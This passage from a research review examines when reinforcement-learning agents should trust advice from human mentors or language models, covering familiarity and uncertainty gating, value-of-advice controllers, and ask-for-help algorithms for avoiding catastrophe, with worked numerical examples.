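A test that detects 80% of the new states is, on average, no better than always obeying the advisor if it also flags about 10% of the familiar ones, and it is worse if it flags more. A threshold at q = 0.5 rejects about half of the states that the advisor met in training. If it also rejected half of the familiar states here, it would lower overall accuracy by about 12 points, even if it caught every new state. If half of all states were new to the advisor, the same threshold would raise accuracy by about 11 points. How strict the threshold should be therefore depends on how common new states are. They were common in Deng and colleagues' task with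 two possible goal rooms, which may be why strict thresholds worked well there. This calculation leaves out one benefit of rejecting advice, which is that an agent that is still learning recovers from a false alarm by improving its own policy.

The calculation also assumes that the agent is competent where the advisor is not. If the agent is right only 25% of the time in states new to the advisor, a perfect test raises accuracy there from 20% to 25% and overall accuracy from 87.5% to 88%. Recognizing that a state is new to both of them still helps if the agent can stop or ask someone else.

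For example, suppose that a correct action earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 10, and stopping earns nothing. Following the advisor earns an average of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 points in a familiar state and 0.2 − 8 = −7.8 in a new one. Over 100 decisions, 10 of them in new states, always following her earns 40.5 − 78 = −37.5 points. Using the agent's own policy, which is 60% accurate, in the new states raises the total to 6.5, and stopping in them raises it to 40.5. Acting is better than stopping only if the chance of being right is above 10/11 (about 91%), so even an agent that is three times as accurate as its advisor in new states should stop there.

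### Language models as advisors

Language models are natural candidates for a familiarity test because they can give advice in almost any situation but vary widely in competence. *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* gives less weight to a model's advice in states where its predictions are spread out. *Uncertainty-Aware LLM-Guided Policy Shaping for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this approach. It trains a small language model on routes found by a search algorithm, then blends the model's advice with the agent's policy, using entropy to set the weights. The paper warns that language models tend to be overconfident. Entropy, like the 95% in the example with four logits, comes from the probabilities alone, so it can be low even in a state unlike anything in the model's training.

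Other systems decide when to consult a language model by measuring how familiar the state is to the agent. In *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026), an agent that had already learned to cross Frozen Lake estimated its uncertainty by running its policy network 100 times with random neurons switched off. If it was too uncertain, it described the situation and its own suggested move to a language model, then followed the model's reply.

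The agent had trained on 8 × 8 maps and almost never reached the goal by itself on smaller ones. With advice from models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, it averaged a reward of 0.95 (the maximum is 1) on 4 × 4 maps, and 0.58 and 0.68 respectively on 7 × 7 maps. With models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, it never averaged more than 0.07. Size alone didn't predict which advisors would be useful, since the agent averaged 0.37 on the smallest maps with a model of 1.5 billion parameters.

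On these maps, the agent was uncertain at every step, so it consulted the model every time. The test correctly detected that the maps were new to the agent but did not measure whether the model could handle them. On new maps of the size it had trained on, the agent gained nothing from advice, and a model of 3 billion parameters lowered its average reward on 8 × 8 maps from 0.79 to 0.71. Monteiro and colleagues tuned the uncertainty threshold separately for each model, and the mid-size models needed a high threshold to suppress their unreliable advice. The threshold therefore set a single level of trust in the advisor for the whole task.

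*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* tested a similar gate on two tasks that require the agent to go to an object. The gate classified nearly every state as uncertain enough to ask about, and the agent scored lower than one that never asked. The paper argues that newness to the agent is the wrong criterion, because a new state needs no advice if all plausible value estimates favor the same action, while a familiar state may need it if a small error would change the choice of action.

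Its own controller predicts the model's possible replies, rather than relying on the model's confidence, and calls the model only if those replies would improve the decision by more than the cost of the call. The controller made about 80 calls per run, compared with roughly 3,400 for an agent that always asked. Its choice of states added little, as the comparison with a fixed schedule had already suggested. It beat an agent given the same number of randomly timed calls in only one of four combinations of task and model.

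### Algorithms that ask for help in new states

Another line of research addresses mistakes that an agent cannot undo. An agent that learns by trial and error will eventually try a disastrous action, so these algorithms make it ask for help in states that are new to it. A familiarity test would do the opposite in the bottom right cell of the table, where the state is also new to the advisor.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent can act or ask a mentor, who shows what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities across all steps. It never observes these probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

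The agent keeps a weight for each policy that the mentor might be following and lowers the weights of those that disagree with her answers. At each step, it picks a policy according to these weights and checks whether the mentor has already answered a question in a nearby state with the action this policy proposes. If she has, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it asks her. It also occasionally asks at random. The method assumes "local generalization", meaning that the loss from using the mentor's answer for a similar state instead of her answer for the current state is at most a constant times the distance between the two states.

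Plaut and colleagues prove that under this assumption alone, an agent that asks the mentor for help less and less often will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the set of policies the mentor might follow is simple enough to learn in the ordinary way, then as the number of steps grows, the agent's risk approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero.

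The share of steps on which the agent asks a question can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each state, the bound on the number of questions in T steps grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this allows 100,000 questions in a million steps when n = 1 and about 720,000 when n = 10.

The guarantee is relative to the mentor. Regret is her chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, so an agent that copies her perfectly has zero regret, however she acts. Suppose the agent meets 100 states that are new to the mentor. She is right in 20% of them, and each wrong action there has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Her chance of avoiding catastrophe in these states is 0.992^100, or about 45%, and the agent is guaranteed about the same chance. An agent that was right 60% of the time by itself would avoid catastrophe 67% of the time. Because the agent doesn't observe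 how safe its actions were, it cannot discover when it would do better alone.

Plaut and colleagues write that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the approach to agents that must also earn reward and never get to start again. To show why the agent needs a mentor, they describe a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing in the agent's experience can show which is which before it chooses. Their agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and again the mentor can be suboptimal. The paper contrasts this with a 2019 result by Kosoy, in which the agent can eventually do as well as possible, even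 with a suboptimal mentor. Kosoy's mentor must take only safe actions and sometimes the best one, so the mentor can be unskilled in a new state but not dangerous.

Cohen and Hutter (2020) reached a similar result by a different method in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent assigns a probability to each of many possible world models. It collects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

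For example, the agent might assign probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to three models. They predict values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 for an untried action, and all predict 0.5 for the usual one. At β = 0.85 the agent considers the first two models, so the untried action has a worst case of 0.8 and the agent tries it. At β = 0.95 it considers all three, and the untried action has a worst case of 0, so it keeps to the usual action. It asks the mentor when her policy might do sufficiently better than its own worst case, or when every option has a worst case of 0.

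In the long run, this agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks her approaches zero. It can also surpass her. For example, if she flips a coin to choose between two actions, and one earns twice as much as the other, the agent comes to favor the better one. The main safety result applies to any event in a certain complexity class that has never happened. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent causes the event for the first time approaches zero, unless the mentor chose the action.

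That exception covers the bottom right cell of the table. When the agent cannot rule out disaster for any action, it hands the decision to the mentor, and the theorem does not limit what she does. To prove that the agent matches her performance, Cohen and Hutter assume only that her policy is among those the agent considers possible. To conclude that a catastrophe probably won't happen, they also have to trust her not to cause one. They note that we might reasonably trust a mentor not to stumble into a complicated disaster, even if she could not recognize the steps leading to it. This makes sense for disasters that take elaborate planning, but it is less reassuring for a driver on ice, where the usual reaction is the dangerous one.

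### When the mentor is still the best source available

A reasonable defense of these algorithms is that a mentor only has to be better than the alternatives. If the agent is right 10% of the time in states new to both of them, following a mentor who is right 20% of the time doubles its chances of being right. A test based only on the mentor's familiarity with the state would reject her advice. People also have general knowledge that a network trained on one task lacks. Someone who has never driven on ice may still know to slow down, for example, so people's accuracy in new situations may often be well above 20%.

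A mentor can also provide information other than an action. In the robot experiment by Koert and colleagues, participants could answer "I don't know", and the people who advised LUNAA's robot took longer over unfamiliar objects. An agent could use either signal to infer that it is in the bottom right cell, although LUNAA's advisors were also quick and wrong about the colored boxes. In the proofs, a mentor who is asked always supplies an action. An agent that could accept "I don't know" would need another option, such as stopping, which is not always safe. A car that stops on a motorway may be in more danger than one that continues slowly.

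An advisor can also be safe without often being right, as Kosoy's assumption suggests. Suppose that in states new to both, the mentor finds the best action 20% of the time but does something harmful only 1% of the time, because she is cautious when unsure. The agent finds the best action 60% of the time and does harm 10% of the time. If the best action earns 1 point, harm loses 10 and other mistakes score 0, following the mentor is worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 points per decision, and the agent's own policy is worth 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The agent should then follow the mentor, even though she finds the best action only a third as often.
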